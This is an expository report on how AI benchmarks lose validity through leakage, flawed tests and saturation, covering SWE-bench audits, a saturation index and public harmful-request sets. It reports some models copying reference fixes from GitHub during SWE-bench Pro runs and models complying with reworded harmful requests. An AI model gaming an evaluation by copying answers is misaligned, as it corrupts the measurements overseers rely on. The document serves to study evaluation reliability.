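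In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues examined 120 of these contests in 2019 and found little overfitting, even with up to 35,000 submissions per contest. In 29 of the 34 contests scored by accuracy, the average gap was within about 2 points and was about equally likely to favor either part. Among the top tenth of submissions in the four busiest contests, gaps were at most about 1 point. The other five contests scored by accuracy either had too little test data or had a split that wasn't truly random. One had a public part of only 90 items, and another had about 4,000 recordings from seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest a test needs at least 10,000 items to be reasonably safe from this kind of overfitting.

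Language-model benchmarks are rarely as large as these Kaggle test sets. HarmBench, for example, has 400 items. Kaggle contestants also never saw the correct answers, whereas anyone can download GSM8K's. The Kaggle results are therefore good evidence that choosing models by their scores on a large, secret test does little harm to the test's validity, but weak evidence that a small, published test will stay valid.

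### Newer comparisons

Many benchmark authors now keep some of their items private from the start. This is cheaper than writing a twin years later, and the same writers produce the public and private items. In 2026, the results were mixed.

*GIM* (2026), which tests models on tasks that combine several kinds of thinking, compared 47 model configurations on its public and private items. The two sets of ability estimates correlated at about 0.97, and no model stood out as doing better on the public items.

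*MCP-Atlas* (2026) tests how well models use software tools, with 500 public and 500 private tasks. Most models did better on the public tasks, with gaps ranging from −0.8 to +9.6 points. The average gap was 8.4 points for OpenAI's models and 3.8 for open-source models. Nearly all the models could have done better on the public tasks because those tasks were easier. That would less easily explain why the gap was about twice as large for OpenAI's models as for open-source ones, but *MCP-Atlas* includes too few models per company to read much into that difference. It treats the gaps as a reason to investigate but doesn't take them as evidence of contamination.

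Models can also score lower on public items than on private ones, the opposite of what leakage would cause. On *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of Australian clinical policy with 30 public and 112 private items, 28 models averaged 3.8 points lower on the public items. The 95% range of 1.5 to 6.3 points reflects only uncertainty from the choice of models. With just 30 public items, a few difficult ones could account for the gap. If leakage later raised public scores by 4 points, the two averages would be nearly equal, which would hide the leakage. A benchmark with private items therefore needs to record the gap at release.

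OpenAI funded the math benchmark FrontierMath and has access to most of its problems and solutions. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the main problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others. In the hardest tier, it solved 25% of the 28 problems OpenAI had and 55% of the 20 that Epoch AI held back. Neither difference was statistically significant. The earlier GPT-5.2 Pro also did better on the held-back problems in that tier, solving 50% of them and 18% of the others, according to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*. The held-back problems may simply be easier. Some of the answers were also wrong. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of the benchmark's problems.

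A model's output can be better evidence of leakage than its score. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* looked for cases where a model stated rules that appeared only in a benchmark's hidden tests. In one task from Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of computer work, the model had to harmonize a melody in the style of Bach. When the researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it included the exact vocal ranges that the hidden tests checked, though the task mentioned none. Vocal ranges are standard enough that the model could have guessed them. But while solving tasks normally, it stated apparent hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor, Kimi K3, and harder test items could not cause that.

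### Comparing items by date

An easier method is to compare a model's scores on benchmark items from before and after its training cutoff, which requires dated items but no new test. The later items cannot have been in the training data, so a lower score on them might mean that the earlier ones were. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025) recounts an early example in which Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor tested GPT-4 on problems from the programming-contest site Codeforces. GPT-4 could regularly solve easy problems from before September 5, 2021, about when its training data ended, but it failed on later ones.

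Developers still use dates this way. When OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra's ability to exploit software flaws, it built an extra test from flaws of the previous three months because it was concerned that the model had seen older ones in training. Epoch AI has a new benchmark of 68 math problems that nobody had solved as of August 2026. As solutions appear, Epoch can drop the problems solved before a model's cutoff and compare all models on the rest.

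The weakness of the method is that newer problems may be harder. A second model with a later cutoff can help estimate how much harder. Suppose one model's cutoff is at the end of 2023, and it scores 60% on problems from 2023 and 50% on problems from 2024. Another model, with a cutoff at the end of 2024, scores 70% and 68%. The second model's training data could include both years' problems, so its 2-point drop suggests that the 2024 problems are slightly harder. The other 8 points of the first model's drop might be due to leakage. This calculation assumes that harder problems lower both models' scores by the same number of points, and that leakage raised the second model's scores equally in both years.

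### When rewriting removes the drop

The wording of the questions can also change the result. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind GSM1k, collected 20,277 math and physics papers posted online between May 2023 and June 2025. They used a language model, o4-mini, to turn theorems from these papers into 1,643 questions. Eight models scored an average of 2.2 points higher on questions from papers posted after their training cutoffs than on questions from earlier papers, with a 95% range of 0.6 to 3.8. One might expect the opposite, since such papers are common in training data.

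The team then made fill-in-the-blank questions by removing important terms from papers' abstracts. On these questions, most scores fell after the cutoff. Three models dropped by 0.7 to 2.3 points on 400 of the papers, and three other models dropped by 3.5 to 5.3 points on papers from an earlier study. But completing an abstract is a different task from working out the consequences of a theorem, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of wording.

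An experiment with LiveCodeBench, a collection of dated programming problems, comes closer. GPT-4 and GPT-4o had done clearly worse on its problems from after their cutoffs. Zhang, Dev and colleagues had o4-mini rewrite 400 problem statements in such a way that the original solutions still worked, and the clear drop disappeared. The results were less tidy for multiple-choice questions about news events listed on Wikipedia:

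| Model | Change after cutoff, original questions | Change after cutoff, rewritten questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | −2.65 points | −0.62 points |
| GPT-4 | −1.04 points | +2.81 points |
| GPT-4o mini | −7.59 points | −4.99 points |

Rewriting removed GPT-4's drop and most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's, but GPT-4o mini kept about two-thirds of its drop.

Zhang, Dev and colleagues wanted to study material that was certainly in a model's training data, so they chose 40 papers from the public training data of OLMo 2 7B. They estimated how strongly each of 10,000 training documents influenced the model's probability of giving a particular answer. The source paper ranked first for 77.5% of fill-in-the-blank questions and 17.5% of questions that a language model had written from the same papers. They conclude that the drop after a cutoff can be absent even when a model has provably trained on the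 source. The experiment makes this plausible but didn't measure a drop, because all 40 papers were in the training data and there were no later papers to compare them with.

One explanation for the lack of a drop is that memorized text helps a model only if the question resembles it closely enough. If so, having seen the source would not inflate the model's scores on the rewritten questions much, and the lack of a drop would be misleading only as evidence about what was in the training data. Another possibility is that the later questions were easier. Zhang, Dev and colleagues suggest that the growing number of papers may contain more trivial results. If that raised later scores by 4 points, it would hide a 4-point loss from the lack of memorized text, which is about the size of the larger drops on the fill-in-the-blank questions.

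Dates alone therefore can't show whether a benchmark is contaminated. A drop in scores may come from harder questions or, in the case of news, from facts the model had no chance to learn, and rewording or easier questions may prevent a drop. A date can show that a model did not train on an item because the item didn't exist yet. Recent items are therefore good material for a fresh form, as long as someone also checks that they are as hard as the old ones.

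## SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro

Each GSM8K problem has one correct answer, but programmers can fix most bugs in several ways, so a coding benchmark can't check a fix against a single answer. SWE-bench, released in 2023, instead uses tests that the software's own developers wrote. Two successors, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, became standard measures of AI coding ability. OpenAI promoted both, then abandoned them in 2026.

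### From a bug report to a score

Each SWE-bench task is built from an issue (a bug report or request) in one of 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub and the changes that resolved it. Those changes include the fix, called the gold patch, and new tests. The model gets the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, but not the tests. After the model edits the code, a program runs tests that failed on the old code, to check that the issue is resolved, and tests that already passed, to check that the edit broke nothing else. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

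Developers wrote the tests in SWE-bench to check one particular fix. In an example from OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), the issue is about a function that ignores one of its settings, but the test requires a warning whose exact wording came out of a discussion that the model can't see.

Such errors mattered to OpenAI's safety work because it used SWE-bench as one of several tests of whether a model could do software engineering unaided. That ability was a key part of the "Medium" risk level for autonomy in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to track severe risks from its models. A test that rejects correct fixes makes a model look less dangerous than it is, while leaked fixes make it look more dangerous, and one score can contain both errors.

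To reduce the first error, OpenAI had 93 developers screen 1,699 SWE-bench tasks. Three developers rated each task, and OpenAI dropped the task if any of them found a serious problem. This removed 68.3% of the tasks. In August 2024, OpenAI released 500 of the remaining tasks as SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o solved 33.2% of them, compared with 16% of the original benchmark. OpenAI warned at the time that models had probably trained on some of the tasks, because the material was public.

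### The audit of Verified

On February 23, 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. The remaining tasks were either too hard for the models or flawed.

OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that the issue never mentioned, such as a function name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the issue didn't describe. For example, one set of changes had resolved three issues, but the task described only one. Another 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

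The 59.4% error rate covers only the 138 tasks OpenAI reviewed, which it chose because o3 had trouble with them. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) converts it to about 82 flawed tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. This is a minimum, since the other 362 tasks may have flaws too. Even so, it is well above the 5% to 10% that the research group Epoch AI had previously estimated, according to its *SWE-bench Verified*.

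The flaws had been there since release, but they mattered more as models improved. GPT-4o failed about 334 of the 500 tasks, so the 82 flawed ones made up at most a quarter of its failures. A model that scores 80.9% fails about 96 tasks, and up to 82 of those could be flawed. A model that solved none of the flawed tasks and all the others would score 83.6%, so progress was bound to slow near that score, as it did.

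### The contamination probe

Some models solved tasks that should have been nearly impossible. GPT-5.2 solved 31 of them, or 6.2% of the benchmark. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue didn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that Django, the web framework involved, had added this parameter around version 4.1.

OpenAI then tested how much models had memorized by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every Verified task. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the task's ID, description, gold patch and tests, and 15 turns to draw out details. GPT-5 could change its prompts or write the first words of the other model's reply. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new information about the task the reply contained. If the rating was "strong", a second judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too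 much.

All three models could reproduce the gold patch or the exact wording of the description for some tasks. Given only a task's ID, Gemini produced the corrected username rule from a Django patch, along with the line numbers.

This proves that the models had seen some of the material, but OpenAI published examples rather than the share of tasks each model remembered. A model that recalls a fix after persistent questioning may not use it when solving the task normally. In one example, Claude Opus 4.5 quoted several lines from Astropy, an astronomy library, but the gold patch deletes those lines, so they appear in the code every model receives at the start of the task. Remembering them shows that Claude knew Astropy well, but is only weak evidence that it had seen the fix.

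The same probe on SWE-bench Pro found fewer and milder cases, and no model reproduced a complete gold patch. If GPT-5's hints had been giving the answers away, models should have reproduced complete patches on Pro too. However, the average Pro fix is 107 lines, while 161 of Verified's 500 tasks need only one or two changed lines, so Pro's patches would be harder to recite in any case. An earlier study by Liang and colleagues, which *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) summarizes, found that models recalled file paths up to 76% of the time for SWE-bench and up to 53% for files from outside it.

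### How much familiarity was worth

None of this shows how much leakage raised scores. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, came closer by rewording the issues, renaming files and functions, reordering the code and rewriting passages near the bug, all without changing what the software did. Four models' solve rates were 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points lower on the disguised tasks. GPT-5.4-mini's fell from 46.8% to 35.6%, so its failure rate rose from 53.2% to 64.4%. If the disguised tasks count as a fresh form, Verified's retained signal for this model was 53.2/64.4, or 0.83.

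The disguise may also have made the tasks harder. Chen, Yang and colleagues tested this by running GPT-5.4-mini on 110 tasks that dated from after its release, and it solved 19 (17.27%) both with and without the disguise. But a drop in the same proportion as on Verified would have been only four or five tasks, which chance could easily hide. Most of the drop on Verified came from the new names, and rewording the issues made little difference. Part of that drop may therefore have come from the models being less able to use their general familiarity with popular projects, which also helps in real work on those projects.

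*BenchChecker* (2026) instead excluded tasks that appeared to be contaminated, which lowered the success rates of the top ten entries on Verified's leaderboard by up to 11.8%. Neither study measured the best models of late 2026. Still, even a 14-point effect would explain less than a third of the rise from 33.2% to 80.9%, and GPT-4o's starting score may have benefited from leakage too. Most of the rise was probably real progress, including better software for running the models, though the last few points are much more doubtful.

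### Pro's rise from 23% to 80%

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which Scale AI had released in September 2025. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da et al., 2025) describes 1,865 tasks from 41 projects. The 731 public tasks come from projects with copyleft licenses, which generally require people who distribute modified versions to share their code. Scale hoped these terms would discourage AI companies from training on the code. Another 858 tasks from similar projects are secret, and 276 come from the private code of startups. To make grading fairer, people wrote a list of requirements for each task and reviewed the tests.

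OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on SWE-bench Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. About a third of this 57-point rise required more generous test conditions but no new model. GPT-5 scored the initial 23.3% at medium reasoning effort, with limits of 50 turns and $2 per task. At high effort, it scored 25.9% under the same limits. It scored 41.8% in a run that, according to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, had no cost limit and allowed 250 turns.

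Models could also look up the answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the analytics firm Artificial Analysis dropped Pro from its coding index in mid-June 2026 because some models had copied fixes from the projects' change histories. A review by Pro's makers found that one frontier model had copied the reference solution from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it still solved 237 of them, so copying had gained it 114 tasks, or 16% of the public set. Such copying is separate from leakage into training data, and blocking internet access and removing the change histories largely prevents it.

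### The retraction and the repair

Pro's tests had been faulty from the start. The day after OpenAI recommended the benchmark, a post on the forum LessWrong, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, reported an audit of 100 random tasks. The most common problem was that tests barely checked the feature they were meant to cover. In one task, the tests required the software to treat "is not one of" as "is one of", so a correct solution would fail.

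OpenAI's own audit began with an automated filter that flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents then examined the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 of them broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and retracted its recommendation after four and a half months. The retraction came on July 8, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*.

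If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solves all the sound ones scores 70%. To reach 80.3%, it must also pass at least a third of the broken ones. Weak tests could account for most of those passes, because the engineers chose them as the most common flaw in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks. Lucky guesses, memory or copying could account for the rest. Some of Pro's defects therefore raised scores, while others lowered them. The audit of Verified looked only at tasks that were hard for o3, and it mainly caught defects that lowered scores.

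Pro's makers responded in October 2026 with a repaired version. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that they repaired 391 public tasks and discarded 89, together 66% of the total. The 66% is not directly comparable with OpenAI's 30%, because 228 of the repairs were mainly to the grading setup or software environment. In 141 of the repaired or discarded tasks, the tests required something missing from the instructions. Engineers checked the repaired instructions by having a colleague who hadn't seen the original task solve it from the new text alone.

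Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks with its internet access blocked. That leaves four failures, too few to rank the best models. The score also suggests that much of the rise on Pro was real, though Dan and colleagues acknowledge that blocking the internet doesn't stop a model from remembering fixes it saw in training. Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that OpenAI itself added a note about evidence of memorization to GPT-5.5's Pro score in April 2026.

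Scale could investigate this by running new models on both the public and the secret tasks. It set the secret tasks aside for this purpose, but keeps the results off its public leaderboards. A rougher check is to compare results on the public and startup tasks. At launch, Claude Opus 4.1 solved 22.7% of the public tasks and 17.8% of the startup tasks, so its failure rate on the public tasks was 0.94 times its failure rate on the startup tasks. A much lower ratio for a newer model might indicate leakage, but a stronger model could also have a lower ratio because the public tasks are easier, as happened with easier images in ImageNet.

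Newly written tasks provide some evidence that the progress is real. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) introduced a benchmark of 100 unpublished code changes, with 76 of the tasks kept secret, in response to the problems with Verified and Pro. It notes that the strongest models also score close together at the top of other benchmarks with tasks written from scratch.

### Why 18 months is not a half-life

Verified lasted 18 months from its release to OpenAI's withdrawal, and Pro lasted about ten. These figures measure time to abandonment, which depends on when someone audits a benchmark and how much error they will tolerate. Artificial Analysis abandoned Pro three weeks before OpenAI did, while Scale AI chose to repair it. Developers may also abandon a benchmark merely because it is saturated.

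Calculating a half-life requires measuring retained signal on at least two dates, so OpenAI's withdrawal of Verified isn't enough to estimate one. OpenAI might have withdrawn it whether it had kept 80% of its signal after 18 months, which would imply a half-life of about 56 months, or only 25%, which would imply nine months.

It is also unclear how valid Verified was at release, because every fix in it was already on GitHub and models could have learned some of them. Any signal lost that way was missing from the start, so its absence isn't decay, much as the part of a stock-market anomaly that was luck can't decay. The damage from the flawed tests grew with the models' ability rather than with time. If models had improved half as fast, the same 82 tasks would have taken longer to dominate the failures.

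Labels showing which tasks each audit found flawed would help date that part of the loss. Anyone could then rescore older models without those tasks and see when the ranking or the rate of progress began to change. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI has not published these labels for either audit.

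## Sixty benchmarks compared by age

GSM8K and the two SWE-bench successors may not be typical, since they attracted close study partly because people already suspected problems with them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) took a broader sample in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, comparing 60 text benchmarks to see which kinds saturate soonest. They started with 190 benchmarks that appeared in 61 reports by major AI developers between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept those that had current leaderboards and appeared in at least five reports, then added others to fill gaps, such as tests in languages other than English. The 60 ranged from 1 to 114 months old. Nearly all of them test knowledge or ability, and only a few, such as AIR-Bench, are about safety.

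Saturation is much easier to measure than lost validity because it requires only published scores, not a new version of the test. But a saturated benchmark may still be valid.

### The saturation index

Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score the benchmark allows. Their index compares the gap between the first and fifth models with the noise in that gap. If the two models score *s*₁ and *s*₅ (as fractions) on a benchmark with *n* items, then

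R = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / √[(*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅)) / √*n*]

S = exp(−R²)

The denominator of R is the standard error of the gap. S is close to 1 when the top five models' scores are close together and close to 0 when they are far apart. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation "high" when S is at least 0.7 and "very high" when it is at least 0.9.

Suppose the best model scores 90% on a 500-item benchmark and the fifth-best scores 88%. The two products in the formula are 0.09 and 0.1056, which sum to 0.1956. Dividing that sum by √500, or about 22.4, and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.094. The gap of 0.02 is 0.21 standard errors, so S is about 0.96, which is very high saturation.

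The usual formula for a standard error divides by *n*, but Akhtar and colleagues divide by √*n*, which treats a 500-item test as if it had about 22 items. With the usual formula, the standard error is 0.020, the gap is 1.01 standard errors, and S is about 0.36, which is only moderate. They chose √*n* because their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and the largest would otherwise have almost no measured noise and hardly ever count as saturated.

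The choice matters a great deal. When Akhtar and colleagues switched to the full sample size, only 18.3% of the benchmarks, or 11 of the 60, stayed in the same category. The order of the benchmarks changed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.92. Both effects are visible in five benchmarks that they discuss in detail:

| Benchmark | Items | Gap between first and fifth | Published index | Index with full sample size |
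|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.99 (very high) | 0.70 (high) |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 points | 0.92 (very high) | 0.14 (low) |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 points | 0.77 (high) | under 0.001 (very low) |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 points | 0.55 (moderate) | under 0.001 (very low) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 points | 0.22 (low) | under 0.001 (very low) |

All five change category but stay in the same order. The index is therefore better for comparing benchmarks than for counting how many are saturated.

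Neither version is clearly right. The 11-point gap on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, is 1.2 standard errors with √*n*, which would not count as statistically significant, and almost nine with the full sample size. But the full sample size accounts only for the luck of which questions are on the test, and leaderboard scores have other errors that don't shrink as a test gets longer. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a Mistral model that scored 58.2% because it copied a Chinese character from the example in the instructions and labeled its answers with Chinese characters instead of A to D. With reworded instructions, it scored 83.9%.

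The two models also answer the same questions and tend to miss the same ones, which makes the gap between their scores less noisy, but both versions treat them as if they had taken separate tests. In the example of 90% against 88%, suppose the models disagree on only 20 questions, and the better model gets 15 of them right. The gap is then about 2.2 standard errors, which is statistically significant, and S falls to less than 0.01. Published averages don't show how often models disagree, so this correction would require results for individual questions.

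### Older benchmarks

By the published index, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation. The share was 42.9% among benchmarks under 24 months old and 54.5% among those over 60 months old. This trend was not statistically significant by itself. Even if those two age groups had included all 60 benchmarks, the standard error of the difference would have been about 13 percentage points, larger than the 11.6-point difference.

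Age mattered more in a regression that predicted the index from nine kinds of property at once, including age, number of items, popularity, answer format and whether the test was public. Age and number of items had the most consistent effects. Once the regression included age, neither popularity nor answer format (multiple-choice or free-form) made a reliable difference. Multilingual benchmarks looked less saturated, but mostly because they were newer. The regression explained 88% of the variation in the index, but with so many predictors and only 60 benchmarks, that close fit could partly reflect quirks of the sample.

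The effect of test size comes partly from how the index is calculated. For a given gap between the top models, more items mean a smaller standard error and a lower S, so larger tests would look less saturated even if size had no effect on the models' scores. Larger tests distinguish models more precisely, but the regression adds little evidence for this. The formula does not include age, so the effect of age is more informative.

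The saturation figures don't fit a simple half-life. If benchmarks saturated at a constant rate and 42.9% had done so by 24 months, at least 75% should have done so by 60 months, but only 54.5% of the oldest group had. The sample may understate the effect of age, because developers tend to drop benchmarks that no longer separate their models, and Akhtar and colleagues included only benchmarks with current leaderboards. Newer benchmarks may also be saturating faster than older ones did at the same age. A single snapshot can't distinguish these explanations, and following each benchmark's scores over time would be a better test.

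Akhtar and colleagues attribute the effect of age to exposure, meaning that developers repeatedly optimize for a fixed test and its items spread into training data. Real progress would produce the same pattern, because people wrote the older benchmarks to challenge weaker models. When MATH-500's problems came out in 2021, the best score in the original paper was 6.9%. McLean and Pontiff faced the same difficulty with stock returns, because trading also became cheaper in the years after publication. They needed a comparison that aged without being published, and the closest equivalent among benchmarks is a private test.

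### Public and private tests

The abstract of *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* states that public test data does not affect resistance to saturation. In slides with the same title, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) write that private test sets have "no protective effect" once people know the general character of their questions. The evidence is a comparison of 56 public benchmarks with four private ones.

The study found no evidence that private tests help, but four private benchmarks are too few to show that they don't. Even the best possible result for private tests, with none of the four saturated, would have missed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. If 29 of 60 benchmarks are saturated, four picked at random have about a 6% chance of all being unsaturated. The regression may be somewhat more sensitive because it uses the index itself and not just the categories, but it relies on the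 same four benchmarks.

Saturation is also the wrong measure for judging private tests. They are meant to stop models from memorizing items, but they can't stop models from getting better at the task. A private test can therefore prevent memorization and still become saturated when every leading model masters the task.

Leakage can make a benchmark look less saturated. Suppose the top five models all score 80% on a 500-item test, so S is 1. If one model trains on the test items and rises to 95%, the gap grows to 15 points and S drops to about 0.09. By this index, the benchmark now separates models much better, but the gap exists because one model trained on the test items. The uneven leakage of HumanEval into ERNIE shows that this could realistically happen.

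Comparing public and private items from the same benchmark is more informative, because both sets have the same age, subject and format. *GreekMMLU* (2026), a test of general knowledge in Greek, reports a correlation of more than 0.99 between models' average scores on its public and private questions. However, a correlation can't detect leakage that helps all models equally, because adding 10 points to every model's public score would leave the correlation unchanged.

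*GIM* also measured the gap between each model's public and private ability estimates. For most models, the gap was well below the margin of error, and even the largest gaps were mostly no bigger than about one standard error. This comparison rules out large leaks better than a correlation does. But both results come from the papers that introduced the benchmarks, written when the public items had had little time to reach training data, so they mainly show that the public and private halves were well matched at the start.

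The larger gaps in *MCP-Atlas* are harder to attribute to an uneven split. *MCP-Atlas* split its tasks at random, so for a model that passes 70% of them, chance would usually make the halves differ by less than 6 points. Chance could explain the 3.8-point average gap for open-source models, but it would rarely produce the 8.4-point gap for OpenAI's models. Leakage or tuning toward the public tasks is a serious possibility, though the gaps alone aren't enough to tell which.

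The design of *NitiBench+* (2026), a test of Thai law, would make such gaps easier to interpret. *NitiBench+* divides 1,670 items into a hidden test of 500, a public set of 498, and a reserve of 672 that will replace the hidden test if it leaks. The public and hidden sets were drawn the same way, with similar numbers of questions from each of 17 areas of law, and have no questions in common. If a later model does much better on the public set than earlier models' results would predict, leakage or tuning is a likely cause.

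Private tests have weaknesses too. Testing a commercial model usually requires sending the questions to the company's servers. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) therefore divide the hidden puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, into two sets of 120. They call one set "semi-private" because commercial systems have already received it, and keep the other for final scoring in a competition.

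Developers can train on problems similar to those in a secret test. Chollet and colleagues argue that current reasoning systems do well where their training covers the subject, and that this has created new forms of contamination even though the test puzzles are private. Developers can also select models for a test they can't see. *NitiBench+* cites an audit of Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes, which found that companies tested dozens of unreleased variants and published the best. Repeated scoring also limits how long a hidden test set stays useful.

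Angulo and colleagues add that nobody can certify in advance that models won't find a benchmark's answers during the test, because whether they do depends on the run. The paper's contamination categories are hard to apply consistently. When two outside reviewers used them to classify documents, agreement was typically poor (a median of 0.21, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

The main argument for private tests is therefore that models can't memorize items they have never received. How much this extends a benchmark's useful life is still unknown. Finding out would require tracking many matched pairs of public and private tests for several years.

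### When saturation is success

A saturated benchmark may still be valid. If every leading model can solve grade-school word problems, a valid test of that skill should give all of them nearly perfect scores. Akhtar and colleagues make this point and describe saturation as neutral. It becomes a problem when people treat it as proof that models have mastered a skill but the test can't support that conclusion.

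The saturation index doesn't distinguish these cases because it uses only the public scores. Suppose the top five models each refuse 99% of the requests in a public safety test. If they also refuse 99% in a fresh form, retained signal is 1. If they refuse only 95% in the fresh form, retained signal is 1% / 5%, or 0.2. The saturation index is 1 either way.

MATH-500, a set of competition math problems, illustrates this ambiguity. The top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, missing between four and nine problems each. They may have mastered the material, but Akhtar and colleagues list the benchmark as having a known contamination problem. Akhtar and Reuel regard saturation on a benchmark with known validity problems as the worst case, because people may wrongly conclude that the results settle a question about models' abilities. The audits of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro showed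 how a high score can hide faulty tests.

Models' scores can also be close when the models haven't reached a benchmark's limit. LiveBench, whose creators regularly replace its questions, had the highest index of the five examples even though the top models scored only about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation, meaning that scores are bunched together well below perfect. A new kind of model may spread the scores out again, as happened with the first version of ARC-AGI. The index doesn't distinguish stagnation from saturation, because it uses the best model's score as a stand-in for the highest possible score, which effectively assumes that the best model has reached the limit.

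Whether saturation matters also depends on what the test is for. A developer choosing between two strong models needs a test that separates them, but a regulator checking that a model meets a minimum standard can use a saturated test if its scores are valid. Many safety evaluations are closer to the regulator's case. If every model earned a valid perfect score on a refusal test, the test would be useless for ranking them, but the result would be good news for safety.

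### A difficulty range that lasted seven weeks

Huang and colleagues measured another kind of aging. One of the two benchmarks in *OpenTWBench* has multiple-choice questions about everyday life in Taiwan, including food, transit rules and public figures. They wanted current models to score near a passing grade, with room to improve, so they tried 2,665 questions on seven models and removed the 969 that all seven answered correctly. The seven models scored between 46.9% and 74.6% on the remaining 1,696 questions.

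Selecting questions this way can't change the ranking of the seven models, since each loses the same number of correct answers, but it might be unfair to other models. Huang and colleagues checked this by selecting questions with six of the models and testing the one left out. Most of the left-out models scored within about 3 points of the other six models' average. The two strongest scored higher, as they had on the full set. The order matched the full set except that Gemma 3 27B and Nemotron Super, which were within a point of each other, swapped places. A new model, Qwen3.8-27B, scored 59.0%, close to the seven models' average of 57.9%.

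Huang and colleagues fixed the selection on August 24, 2026. By October 14, about seven weeks later, only 29 of the 108 models on their leaderboard scored within the original range, and 22 scored above it. The highest score was 91.6%, from a Gemini model.

The benchmark still ranked models well, however. Its ranking of 107 models correlated at 0.97 with their ranking on the other *OpenTWBench* benchmark, which uses questions from Taiwan's national examinations. Part of that agreement comes from including very weak models and models that ignored the required answer format on both tests. Among the top 20 models on the examination questions, the correlation was still 0.89. Huang and colleagues conclude that a benchmark has two lifetimes, a short one in which a stated range of scores stays accurate and a longer one in which the benchmark can still separate models.

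All seven models used for the selection had downloadable weights, and none was among the strongest available; one, Llama 3.3 70B, dated from 2024. A leading commercial model might already have scored above 74.6% on the day Huang and colleagues fixed the range, but they had no such score. The 22 models above the range therefore don't show how much the best models improved in seven weeks, and seven weeks is not a half-life, even for the shorter lifetime. The 22 results are also not evidence that the questions leaked, because better knowledge of Taiwan would raise scores in the same way.

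Huang and colleagues published the difficulty of each question so that others can use newer models to select a new set. There may not be enough hard questions for the strongest models. The Gemini model missed only about 142 of the 1,696 questions, so a set on which it scored 50% could have at most about 285.

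## Public sets of harmful requests

In 2026, ten AI models refused nearly every request in AdvBench, HarmBench and StrongREJECT, three well-known public tests of AI safety. The same models complied with most of these requests after researchers had them reworded. It is unclear how much of this difference is due to the tests losing validity after publication.

### What the three sets contain

AdvBench came out in July 2023 with *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, a paper about an automated jailbreak. Later studies use one part of it, a list of about 500 harmful instructions. An attack succeeds if the model makes a reasonable attempt to carry out the instruction, which a human sometimes has to judge. According to the paper, most safety-trained models would refuse these instructions if asked directly. The aim was to measure how often the attack overcame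 a refusal, not how often models refuse.

Language models wrote AdvBench's 520 instructions, and many are near-copies of each other. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) found that 24 of them ask how to make a bomb, and *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) counted only 58 distinct behaviors. If a model treats near-copies alike, AdvBench is effectively a 58-item test, and the margin of error on a 4% failure rate is about 5 percentage points instead of 1.7.

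HarmBench followed in February 2024. It has 400 text requests and 110 that include images. Some later studies use only the 200 plain text requests, which resemble AdvBench's. Mazeika and colleagues trained a language model to grade most replies. It counts any clear attempt to comply as a failure of the tested model's safety training, even if the reply is a malicious program that doesn't run. Mazeika and colleagues forbid developers of attacks and defenses to tune on 410 of the requests, or on others with the same meaning. But they published those requests, so the rule depends on developers' honesty.

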